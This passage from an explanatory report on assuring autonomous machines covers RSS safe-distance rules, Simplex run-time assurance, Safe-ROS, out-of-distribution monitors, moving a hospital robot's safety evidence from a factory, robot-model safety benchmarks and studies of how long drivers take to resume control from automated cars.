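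A second part of the rule, the proper response, sets out what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small. The car may keep accelerating at up to *a* for the reaction time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction. Any collision must begin from an unsafe gap, and every unsafe gap begins at a moment when the distance was still just sufficient. The proper response from that moment prevents the collision, and the same argument applies to the next unsafe gap.

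This guarantees that the car will not run into the one in front, as long as that car never brakes harder than *B* or reverses. Other accidents are still possible, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, and they base the rules on the legal duty to take reasonable care.

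What counts as reasonable depends on the values chosen. If *B* is infinite, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, and the 40 metres in the example become 65. If *B* is too low, a car with good brakes can violate the assumption, and the proof no longer holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. They are right that mathematics cannot settle the choice, because choosing means weighing the flow of traffic against the risk from an unusually hard stop.

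Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the formula as part of a project to validate RSS and found a case that it misses. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second comes up behind a lorry travelling at 10. The car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the lorry at only 2, and the car reacts in half a second without accelerating. The formula requires a gap of 10 metres, but the car gains 15.3 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so it would crash. The formula compares only where the two vehicles stop, so it misses a collision that happens before then. The original proof relies on the rear car braking less strongly than the front one, but the statement of the result omits that condition. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover the missing case.

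The formula's input values are harder to correct. Koopman and colleagues list road slope, bends, worn or overheated brakes and tyre pressure among the things that change how quickly a car stops. Few people would want a car that kept the long distance needed on an icy hill even on a flat, dry road. They propose dividing the operational design domain into small regions, called micro-ODDs, and proving safety separately in each. For the hospital robot, a dry floor and a wet floor could be two such regions, with limits of 1.96 and 1.44 metres a second. The uncertainty is then easier to locate, because each proof is exact and only the robot's choice of region is in doubt, but detecting water on the floor is as hard as before.

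### The Simplex architecture

Engineers still have to build the machine so that the proven rule overrides the unproven software whenever the two conflict. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, attributes to Sha (2001). It combines a complex controller that performs well but is unverified, a simple, verified backup controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

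*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) sets out the switching rule. At each time step, the module predicts where the complex controller's command would take the machine. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the module passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup takes over. Suppose the hospital robot is 1.70 metres from a wall, moving at 1.5 metres a second on the dry floor, with 12.5 centimetres to spare. A command to continue at that speed would bring it 15 centimetres closer in the next tenth of a second, so the module switches to full braking now.

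*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that RSS fits the same pattern. The driving software is the complex controller, the proper response is the backup, and the safe distance is the condition for switching. Control returns to the driving software only when the gap exceeds the safe distance by some margin, which prevents constant switching.

A barrier-function filter would have braked the robot gently and earlier, whereas the Simplex switch does not intervene until almost the last moment and then brakes hard. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a drawback of each. Filters can chatter, which means they alternate rapidly between commands. A Simplex system lets the complex controller act only within the backup's certified region, and engineers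 who are unsure of their calculations will certify a small one. Jäger and colleagues gave a path-following mobile robot several backup controllers and had it calculate the safe region for its current circumstances, which enlarges the space in which the complex controller may act. The design kept the robot safe when they injected faults, and when its main controller had been trained to imitate examples.

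The architecture partly solves the problem of updates. If the safety argument rests on the backup and the decision module, the manufacturer can retrain the complex controller every week without losing the evidence. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft, describes this separation as the design's main attraction for components that change quickly. It also claims that nobody had stated precisely when the separation holds, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions. This could happen if engineers measured how often the decision module misses a hazard while the old controller was driving. A retrained controller may take the robot closer to doorways or faster round corners, where the module misses more hazards, and the measured miss rate would then no longer apply even though the module hasn't changed.

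The decision module also needs to know where the obstacles are. If it uses the same scanner as the complex controller and the scanner misses a thin drip stand, *D* becomes the distance to the wall behind, so the module keeps the robot a safe distance from the wall but not from the stand. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to shared faults, which are frequent in learned components, and applies the Simplex pattern to perception. A second sensor of a different kind helps, but engineers then have to show that the two rarely fail together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also handle sensing statistically, with independent sensors and about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. Koopman and colleagues point out that even a single sensor always has some chance of giving a run of bad readings, and a vehicle that must brake now cannot wait for enough readings to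 make that chance negligible.

A robot can avoid collisions and still fail to deliver medicines to a hospital ward. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), run-time assurance for driving has mostly dealt with avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and less with whether the vehicle can still complete its journey.

### What Safe-ROS verified

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) show how much work a very small guarantee takes. They built a safety system at the University of Manchester for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear stores. The robot's navigation runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robot software that was not designed for formal verification. A separate program monitors the laser scanner and enforces one rule, that the robot must stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres.

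They used a model checker, which explores every possible run of a program, to confirm that whenever the decision program holds the belief "too close", it eventually holds the belief "stopped". (A belief here is a stored value.) They also studied the node between the navigation software and the wheels. Using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, they proved that the node sends a speed of zero when the safety program has requested a stop, and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. The proof covers a Dafny model of the node, but the robot runs a version written in Python.

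They also tested the system in simulation and in a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which they moved while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected something inside the threshold. In simulation, the safety system intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation software to keep the robot away from obstacles, which suggests that the protection was needed.

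The proved property is weaker than the written rule, which requires the robot to stop immediately. The model checker cannot express explicit times, so the proof establishes only that the robot stops eventually. A machine with the hospital robot's reaction time and dry-floor braking could stop within 5 centimetres only if it was moving slower than about 0.14 metres a second. The property also concerns the program's belief that the robot has stopped. The program records that belief straight after it sends the stop command, so the property would still hold if the brakes had failed.

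Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. The proof does not account for perception errors, message delays or uncertainty in the motors. The safety program shares a computer and a scanner with the navigation software it supervises, although the final design calls for separate ones. Stopping may not be safe if the robot halts beside a hazard, and they have not shown that the two systems together make a safe robot. They also concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do what the program does now. The case for software depends on planned features that a cut-off could not provide, such as driving back to the door.

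### Monitors for unfamiliar input

A rule about distance works only for obstacles that the robot's sensors detect. Engineers therefore add another kind of run-time monitor, meant to detect input unlike anything in the training data (called out-of-distribution input), such as a patient wrapped in a foil blanket. A typical monitor scores each camera frame for unfamiliarity and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. One way to obtain the score is to train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ.

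Such monitors struggle because dangerous frames are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of dangerous frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and that one frame in 10,000 is dangerous. (These figures are illustrative.) A million frames contain 100 dangerous ones, and the monitor catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 produce 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

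At ten frames a second, this means about six false alarms a minute. A robot that stopped for all of them would hardly move, and a porter checking each one would probably soon start dismissing them. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall roughly a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000.

The monitor could reduce false alarms by waiting for two alarms in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, false alarms would fall to one in 10,000, the monitor would still catch 90% of dangers that last for two frames, and nearly half of its alarms would be real. The true improvement is smaller because successive frames show almost the same scene, so glare that causes an error in one frame is still there in the next. Waiting for each extra frame also leaves less time to react.

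Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more dangers. Unfamiliar input is also often harmless. New curtains on the ward may trigger an alarm, while a thin film of water on a familiar floor may not. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) therefore call for monitors that pick out the uncertainty relevant to the robot's current task. They add that when robots are built on very large models, training several such models for comparison takes too much computing power. Developers can also seldom inspect the training data, which may include much of the internet, so it is unclear what would count as unfamiliar.

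### Machines that cannot simply stop

The braking example works because a wheeled robot on a level floor stays put once it has stopped, which is not true of many other machines. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that no response is safe for every robot, because an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching somebody. A two-legged robot that loses power in mid-stride while helping a patient out of bed may fall on the patient. Even a wheeled machine can stop in the wrong place, as fleets of self-driving cars have done in traffic.

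For a walking robot, engineers have to replace "can stop in time" with something like "can still place its foot for the next step and reach a stable stance". Ames and colleagues describe part of such a calculation for DURUS, a two-legged robot that walks across stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres means a fall. They draw two circles and require the moving foot to stay inside one and outside the other, so that it can land only on the stone. In simulation, the robot crossed stones at varying distances without breaking either condition. The method requires the position of the next stone and an accurate model of the robot, and it guarantees where the foot lands only while the motors can deliver the necessary forces.

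The minimal risk condition for such a machine depends on what it is doing. Putting down a tray and then crouching may be safe in a corridor but not on a staircase. Engineers therefore need a verified backup for each kind of situation and a reliable way of choosing between them. This makes the supposedly simple controller much more complex. Ships raise a similar problem, and one trial project has tried to define the boundary within which an autonomous ship is safe.

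### Robots whose tasks nobody can list

All these methods require someone to specify in advance which states are unsafe. Sinha and colleagues argue that this is not feasible for general-purpose robots, which take instructions in ordinary language and might cook, clean and look after a child on the same day. Such a robot must not leave a blanket on a heater, serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, or mix bleach with ammonia when told to clean the kitchen. They call avoiding such hazards semantic safety, because whether an action is dangerous depends on what the objects are and what people will do with them.

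The hospital robot's *h* depends on two numbers, a distance and a speed. To write an equivalent for peanuts, engineers would need a variable for what is in the food, another for who will eat it, and more for every other hazard of this kind. They may be able to manage a single hazard. For example, a kitchen robot could check each meal against a list of allergies, and engineers could verify that check as thoroughly as the stop rule in Safe-ROS. But no one can list every hazard. The harm may also come long after the action, so a monitor that looks one time step ahead would not flag a blanket on a cold heater.

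Sinha and colleagues suggest that the monitors for such robots may have to be "safety generalists", with an understanding as broad as the robot's. This would undermine the reasoning behind Simplex, which works because the backup and the decision module are simple enough to verify. If the monitor is another large learned model, engineers have to assure it by testing, and it may fail in the same situations as the robot if both models learned from similar data. Such a monitor could still prevent a good deal of harm, but it would not provide a proof of safety. Sinha and colleagues present a research agenda, not experimental results, and how well such monitors can work remains an open question.

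Engineers can still prove that a general-purpose robot will stay within limits on speed, force and distance, given the usual assumptions about its sensors and motors. These limits can prevent some injuries even when the robot misunderstands its task, but they won't stop it from gently handing a one-year-old an uncut blueberry, which the child could choke on. A hospital could reduce that kind of risk by restricting the robot to a short list of tasks and objects that engineers have analysed. The robot would then have a narrow operational design domain again and lose much of the versatility for which the hospital bought it.

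## Performance tests: moving a capability to a new setting

The hospital's robot learned to avoid obstacles in a factory. Performance tests can measure whether it avoids them equally well on the ward. But the risk also depends on who is in the corridor, so these tests give the hospital only part of the information it needs.

### Equal performance, unequal risk

A move can change a machine's inputs, such as the light and the shapes its sensors pick up. It can also bring new hazards, different people, worse consequences from the same error, and a different view of how much risk is acceptable. To separate performance from the rest, assume that the robot's detector misses one person in 10,000 in both places. The expected number of serious injuries a year is

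*N* = *E* × *m* × *c* × *s*

where *E* is the number of encounters with people in a year, *m* the chance of missing a person, *c* the chance that a miss leads to a collision, and *s* the chance that a collision causes a serious injury.

In the factory, the robot meets 20 people a day. They are trained adults who nearly always step aside, so *c* is 0.1, and they wear work boots, so *s* is 0.01. In the hospital, it meets 800 people a day. Half of those it misses cannot get out of the way in time, and one collision in five causes a serious injury, such as a broken hip from a fall. With these illustrative values, we would expect one serious injury in about 1,400 years in the factory and nearly three a year in the hospital. A detection test would give the same result in both buildings. To make the hospital as safe as the factory, the detector would have to miss no more than one person in 40 million.

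The factory's rate is not necessarily the right target for a hospital, and no performance test can settle what the target should be. Factory workers are trained and paid, and can object to a machine through their union or manager. Patients did not choose to share a corridor with a robot, which is a reason to accept less risk, though a hospital might accept more if the robot brought urgent medicines sooner.

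Tests of the machine alone also miss changes in how people work once it is in use. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, give the example of intensive-care technology that could take nurses away from the bedside. They reviewed 22 trial projects from the York programme and found that only one, which adapted Copenhagen ambulance software for Wales, used a method for studying the whole workplace.

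### How much performance drops

Testers measure how much performance software loses in a new setting by running it in both the old and new settings and comparing the error rates. In 2019, in an early example from medicine, Tschandl and colleagues compared machine-learning software with clinicians at classifying skin lesions. According to Preston and colleagues, the software was more accurate than a clinician on images similar to those it had learned from, but its performance dropped significantly on other images. The result is too old to indicate how accurate current software is, but comparing performance on the two kinds of images is still a good model for a transfer test.

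Engineers can predict part of a loss before the move. Take a car whose detector finds 99% of pedestrians in dry weather and 80% in heavy rain (again, illustrative values). In a city where a tenth of the driving is in heavy rain, it finds

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80% = 97.1%

In a city where half the driving is in heavy rain, the detector finds 89.5% of pedestrians. The share it misses rises from 2.9% to 10.5%, although it performs exactly as before in each kind of weather. A robotaxi company entering a new city can calculate this without new road tests if it has tested the detector separately in each kind of weather and knows the local climate.

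The calculation assumes that the 99% and the 80% also apply in the new city. They may not if the streets have unfamiliar signs, or if the cars are larger than those in the training data and hide more of a child at the kerb. Only a test in the new city can measure the loss from such differences.

### From simulation to real robots

A simulator is also a setting, and engineers do much of their testing there because nobody can be hurt in a simulated collision. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists what a simulation may leave out, including faults in sensor readings, the physics of contact, delays in motors and networks, and the ways people adapt to a machine. Small omissions can matter. For example, the hospital robot with its load of linen, moving at 1.5 metres a second on a dry floor, stops in 1.58 metres, but a simulator that ignored its reaction time would give 1.13 metres.

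Some navigation programs are tested on how well they follow written directions through simulated buildings. These tests commonly let a program that runs into a wall slide along it and carry on. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) measured the effect of sliding on six published programs, using 1,839 routes that were not used in training. With sliding allowed, between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful runs included contact with an obstacle. When obstacles blocked the way instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, depending on the program. Much of the measured success therefore depended on sliding, which real walls might not allow.

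The simulator records a contact whenever it has to shorten a forward step. It doesn't model the force of an impact, so the figures are not damage rates. Both versions of the test ran in simulation, so the loss on a real robot could be larger or smaller.

In the same experiment, Pham and colleagues added a guard, a run-time monitor that blocks a forward step if depth readings or an earlier blockage at the same spot suggest a collision. With sliding switched off, the guard removed 62% to 98% of the colliding steps in five programs and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 points. It needed no retraining and used the same distance thresholds for every program. Depth and recent movement also predicted collisions better than the programs' scores for their own choices did. A simple safety function may therefore be easier to move from one machine to another than the navigation software it protects,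 although it still depends on what the depth sensor can detect.

### General-purpose robots in unseen homes

Some developers hope to avoid the problem by training one model on so many places and tasks that a new setting differs little from those in its training data. Physical Intelligence, which develops models to control many kinds of robot, expects them to spread "from homes to hospitals, offices, warehouses, and factories".

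*π0.5* (2025) reports a test of the π0.5 model in three real homes that were absent from its training data. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It controlled wheeled robots with two arms, which had to put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer. The robots succeeded consistently, and their scores, averaged over ten attempts at each task in each home, were similar to those in the mock homes used for most of the paper's comparisons.

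To test whether variety in training was responsible, the researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version saw the same number of distinct examples, so the versions differed in the variety of places, not the amount of data. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 performed about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. Without the data from other kinds of robot and from the web, performance was significantly worse, even for a version trained in the test homes. This is good evidence that broad training can prevent most of the loss in performance when a robot enters a new home, at least for these tasks.

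The scores measure progress on a task. In the dishes test, the robot earns one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for placing it in the sink. The scoring rules contain no deduction for breaking a plate or bumping into someone. The results exclude attempts cancelled because of robot failures, time limits or other causes, although an assessor would want to know what happened in them. The model's commands went to simple motor controllers with no collision detection. The paper also describes recurring failures, such as difficulty with unfamiliar drawer handles, and a robot that opened and closed the same drawer several times.

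Ten attempts are also too few to establish safety. Even if all ten were harmless, the true rate of harm could be as high as 26% per attempt, at 95% confidence. *RoboArena* (2025), which ranks seven general-purpose models by testing them on real robots, describes 44 attempts per model as typical of such evaluations. If all 44 were harmless, the true rate could still be as high as 6.6%.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a successor that can sometimes combine skills to perform new tasks. The model folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had collected no laundry data with those arms. It succeeded about as often as expert human operators who were using the arms for this task for the first time. The company reports that success rates still drop in new settings, from often above 90% on tasks in the training data to between 60% and 80% for new tasks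 or new pairings of task and robot. A robot asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer completed part of the job, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

Physical Intelligence had to search for a long time to find out what the model could have learned about air fryers. The company found two recordings of robots closing one and some material in a public dataset. If developers cannot easily tell what is in the training data, they cannot be sure whether a model that passes a test has transferred a capability to a new setting or had already practised in that setting.

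### Success without safety

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often robots do something dangerous while succeeding at a task. It adds safety rules to two existing simulated benchmarks without changing the tasks. A run breaks a rule if, for example, the arm presses on furniture with more than 200 newtons, pushes an unrelated object more than 5 millimetres, or tilts a held object more than 15 degrees when the task doesn't require it.

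On tabletop tasks, fifteen models succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet each broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of runs and followed all the rules in 77.6%. On kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of successful runs broke a rule, depending on the model. Many of these violations, such as moving a salt shaker by 6 millimetres, would injure nobody. But the simulations contained no people, so the tests could not detect injuries to people, which matter most in a hospital.

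Better performance seems to improve safety up to a point. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another simulated benchmark, more capable models tended to be safer. For one of the stronger models, 12.5% of successful runs were unsafe, compared with 37.5% for another model. Unsafe failures were also more common than unsafe successes, so a robot that fails less often has fewer chances to cause harm. But among models that already succeed most of the time, a higher success rate is a poor guide to safety. Fan and colleagues found that GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but kept to the rules less often. Training directly on safety labels raised π0.5's share of safe runs on one set of tabletop tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%.

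Developers have published little about safety in workplaces. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use. The highest-scoring model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met about 12% of them. Nearly half the models met the criterion for handling several tasks, but only 3.4% met any criterion for safety and compliance. A language model made the judgements from published papers, with instructions to reject any criterion that the paper did not clearly support. In a check on three of the robot models, it missed 22.6% of the criteria that an expert accepted, so the scores are probably too low. Companies may also have done safety work that they haven't published, but a hospital cannot rely on that work.

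Broad training has reduced how much a robot's task success drops in a new home. The tests do not show a similar reduction in harm, because most did not measure harm and those that did had no people in the scene.

### Reusing evidence

Car parts suppliers often develop a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down what it assumes the car will demand of the part and what the rest of the car will provide. It then designs and verifies the part against those assumptions and gives them to the carmaker along with the part. The carmaker must confirm that each assumption holds in the actual vehicle. If one does not, engineers must change the part or the car, or show that the difference is harmless.

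The factory robot's supplier could treat the braking system this way, stating that the robot stops within a given distance if the floor's coefficient of friction is at least 0.4. A mopped hospital floor with a coefficient of 0.2 violates that written assumption, and engineers can find the problem in the documentation before they test the robot on a wet floor. The method fails when nobody thinks to record or check an assumption. This happened with software that Ariane 5 reused from an earlier rocket, and it led to the loss of Ariane 5's first flight in 1996.

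A general-purpose model is harder to describe in this form. Its most important assumption would be that its input resembles its training data, which engineers cannot reliably check. Such descriptions are becoming more necessary because in October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models in a beta service that lets customers adapt them and run them on their own robots. The supplier cannot know every setting in which customers will use a model. A company building a hospital robot on one would need to know the model's assumptions about cameras, nearby people and, since the service runs the model in the cloud, network delay.

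Modular assurance cases apply the same principle to the safety argument. Engineers divide the argument into modules, such as one for the battery and one for the brakes, and Goal Structuring Notation allows one module to rely on a claim argued in another. A contract records what each module needs from the others, so engineers don't have to re-examine the whole argument when the system moves to a new setting. For example, the battery module may need to state only the charger and the temperature range, and its evidence remains valid if these stay the same. The approach is weaker for hazards that arise between modules, such as the extra blocked junctions that a lower speed limit on wet floors could cause.

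An argument from past use relies on the service record. ISO 26262 permits a version of it, called proven in use, for parts whose design and conditions of use stay the same or nearly so. The factory robot worked for two years without injuring anyone, over about 14,600 encounters with people. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only injury rates above roughly one in 4,900 encounters. With 800 encounters a day in the hospital, a rate at that limit would mean an injury about every six days, even if patients were no easier to hurt than factory workers. The record is better evidence about the motors and wheels, which have run for thousands of hours and work much the same way in both buildings.

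### The factory robot's evidence in the hospital

With the assumptions written down, the hospital's engineers can sort the evidence item by item.

| Evidence from the factory | Use in the hospital | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Battery tests | Carries over | Same battery, charger and temperature range |
| Proof that a stop command overrides the navigation software | Carries over | Depends on code and wiring that the move leaves unchanged |
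| Stopping-distance formula | Carries over | The physics is the same |
| Values for friction, load and braking | Needs checking | Wet floors and tall loads of linen |
| Laser scanner tests | Needs checking | Glass doors, bright windows and thin drip stands |
| Two years of logs | Needs checking | Useful for mechanical faults, very weak for injuries |
| Detection tests | Must be made anew | New software, and people with crutches and walking frames |
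| List of hazards | Must be made anew | Patients can fall, and a stopped robot can block a resuscitation team |
| Training and instructions for people nearby | Must be made anew | Visitors and patients will have had no training |

The detection tests would take longest. Showing at 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one person in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, by the formula used earlier for road deaths. At 800 encounters a day, that is more than five weeks of testing, with someone walking beside the robot ready to stop it. Showing a miss rate below one in 40 million, which would make the hospital as safe as the factory in the earlier example, would take about 410 years at the same rate.

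The hospital can reduce the other factors in the injury formula instead. If the robot worked only at night, it might meet 40 people a day. Driving slowly might give nine out of ten people the detector missed time to move away, and a soft bumper might cut the chance of serious injury in a collision to 2%. If the detector still missed one person in 10,000, the expected rate would be one serious injury in about 340 years. The engineers would also need evidence for each of those values, but crash tests and a few weeks of counting people in corridors could provide much of it.

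## Experiments with people: taking back control

When a bed blocks its way, the hospital robot can usually stop and wait for a porter. A car at 130 kilometres an hour travels 36 metres in every second its driver takes to look up from a film, so researchers have done most of their handover experiments with cars. SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in stated conditions and the driver may look away, but has to take over when the car signals.

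### From the alert to stable control

A takeover begins with an alert, which may be a sound, a light or a vibration in the seat. The driver then has to shift attention from the film to the road and build up situation awareness, for example by noticing a lorry in the next lane, realising that it blocks the way round an obstacle, and foreseeing that it will be alongside in two seconds. The driver decides whether to brake or steer, acts on the controls, and brings the car back to stable driving. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* groups the driver's steps into perception, cognition, decision-making and response.

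These steps overlap, and drivers' hands can reach the wheel well before they understand the situation. In one simulator experiment, drivers touched the wheel 1.5 seconds after a 5-second warning began and 1.8 seconds after a 7-second one began. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that the time drivers need to get physically ready varies little between situations, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex. A busy road takes longer to understand than an empty one. Detecting hands on the wheel therefore does not show whether the driver has understood the situation.

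Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study of 37 people, participants instead took control by pressing a red button on the steering wheel, which they could do without looking at the road. Even firm braking doesn't prove that a driver has understood the situation, because people also brake to gain time when they are unsure.

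### Warnings of five and seven seconds

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, tested 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator. The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 kilometres an hour while the driver did a visually demanding task on a screen. The researchers had told the drivers that the system was flawless and did not need watching. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a crash in the lane, and an alarm sounded at the same moment. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would reach the crash, and half had 7. A comparison group drove the same road manually, without an alarm.

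With 5 seconds' warning, drivers who braked did so after 2.06 seconds on average, and those who steered did so after 2.27. With 7 seconds' warning, the averages rose to 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. Drivers spent part of the extra time deciding and part on the manoeuvre.

The driving was worse than these times suggest. Each driver's strongest acceleration, including braking and cornering, averaged 6.8 metres per second squared after a 5-second warning, compared with 2.9 for manual drivers who had the same time. After a 7-second warning it averaged 5.7, compared with 1.8. Only a minority of drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty, but if another car had been in the blind spot, some drivers could have hit it. Three drivers who had 5 seconds made a needless full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

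The analysis covered only 15 drivers given 5 seconds' warning and 13 given 7, with an average age of about 28. The difference in acceleration between the two warning times was not statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that distracted drivers take over roughly than that 7 seconds is safer than 5. One advantage is that each driver faced only one emergency, so nobody had practised it.

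Two seconds' warning is too short. In *Emergency automation off*, few drivers who had been watching a video could deal safely with a hazard at 2 seconds' notice, but most could at 5 or 8. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars that gave even less notice, with alerts that came on average 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the car left its lane. An alert that late can help only a driver who is already watching the road and has their hands close to the wheel.

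### Takeovers without a rush

Many takeovers need not be emergencies, because a car can predict its motorway exit minutes in advance. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to read a newspaper or monitor the system, and to resume control when prompted, with no hazard ahead. Drivers took considerably longer than in the published emergency experiments, and times were longer and more varied for those reading than for those monitoring. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Claims Journal (2017). Eriksson and Stanton concluded that manufacturers should design for the whole range of times instead of the average.

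A driver who took 25 seconds might have been able to take over in five. With no reason to hurry, a sensible driver first puts away the newspaper, adjusts the seat and checks the mirrors. In another experiment, people given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average. Long times in relaxed conditions therefore overstate how long drivers would need in an emergency, but drivers who take over quickly in an emergency may skip the checks that make a takeover safe.

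### What lengthens a takeover

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. To estimate the effect of each condition, Zhang and colleagues compared results within each experiment, where the simulator and instructions were the same.

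| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| A visual task with nothing in the hands | 0.29 seconds slower |
| An alert that the driver can anticipate | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
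| An alert with sound, compared with a visual one alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The time budget is the time between the alert and when the driver must be in control. The findings in the rows on closed eyes, anticipation and sound are less certain than the others because each is based on five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, though few experiments have included people over 80.

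Much of the delay from a phone seems to come from moving the arms, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the alert. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed screen for watching films in a car where the driver might have to take over urgently. They also advise against treating a short takeover time as a goal in itself, because people act fastest, and often badly, when they are in most danger.

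### Why averages are a poor guide

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives about 2.72 seconds as the generally accepted minimum time a driver needs to regain control safely. The figure is an average of averages, so many drivers in the experiments took longer. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget, because accidents depend on the slowest drivers.

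Takeover times typically cluster at the short end, with a long tail of slow ones. A lognormal distribution has this shape. It is a distribution in which the logarithm of the time follows the normal bell curve. Take an invented example with a median of 3 seconds and a spread of 0.6, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The share of people who need longer than *t* seconds is

1 − Φ(ln(*t*/3) / 0.6)

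where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For *t* = 10, ln(10/3) is 1.204, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.007. About 2.2% of a normal distribution lies above that value, so about one person in 45 needs more than 10 seconds. The 99th percentile, the time that only one person in 100 exceeds, is

3 × e^(0.6 × 2.326) ≈ 12.1 seconds

The mean is only 3.6 seconds. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels 130 metres in that time, 361 metres in 10 seconds and 437 metres in 12.1 seconds.

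Two groups of drivers can have the same mean time to take back control and very different risks. If the spread were 0.3 instead of 0.6 and the mean were still 3.6 seconds, only about one person in 5,500 would need more than 10 seconds. If a manufacturer reports only the mean, an assessor can't tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a higher mean tended to have a higher standard deviation, so the mean is a rough sign of the spread. They still ask researchers to publish every individual time.

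The published averages also leave out drivers who never responded. If 1% of drivers are asleep and miss the alert, the share who fail to take over within 10 seconds rises from 2.2% to 3.2%. If drivers had 20 seconds, less than 0.1% of those awake would be too slow, but the 1% who are asleep would still not respond.

*The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control* (Gaspar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) analysed several simulator studies of ordinary handovers of the kind that occur in slow motorway traffic. Some drivers failed to resume control when they had 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds. Success was lowest at 4 seconds, but it was also lower at 10 than at 6, 8 or 15. The dip at 10 seconds may partly reflect differences between the studies. Drivers who succeeded generally began within a few seconds, even when they had much longer. The results suggest that extra time does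 little for a driver who hasn't started to respond.

Liang and colleagues similarly conclude from their review that outcomes improve as the time budget rises above what the driver needs, then worsen if it becomes unnecessarily long. One reason is that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

### Simulators and real roads

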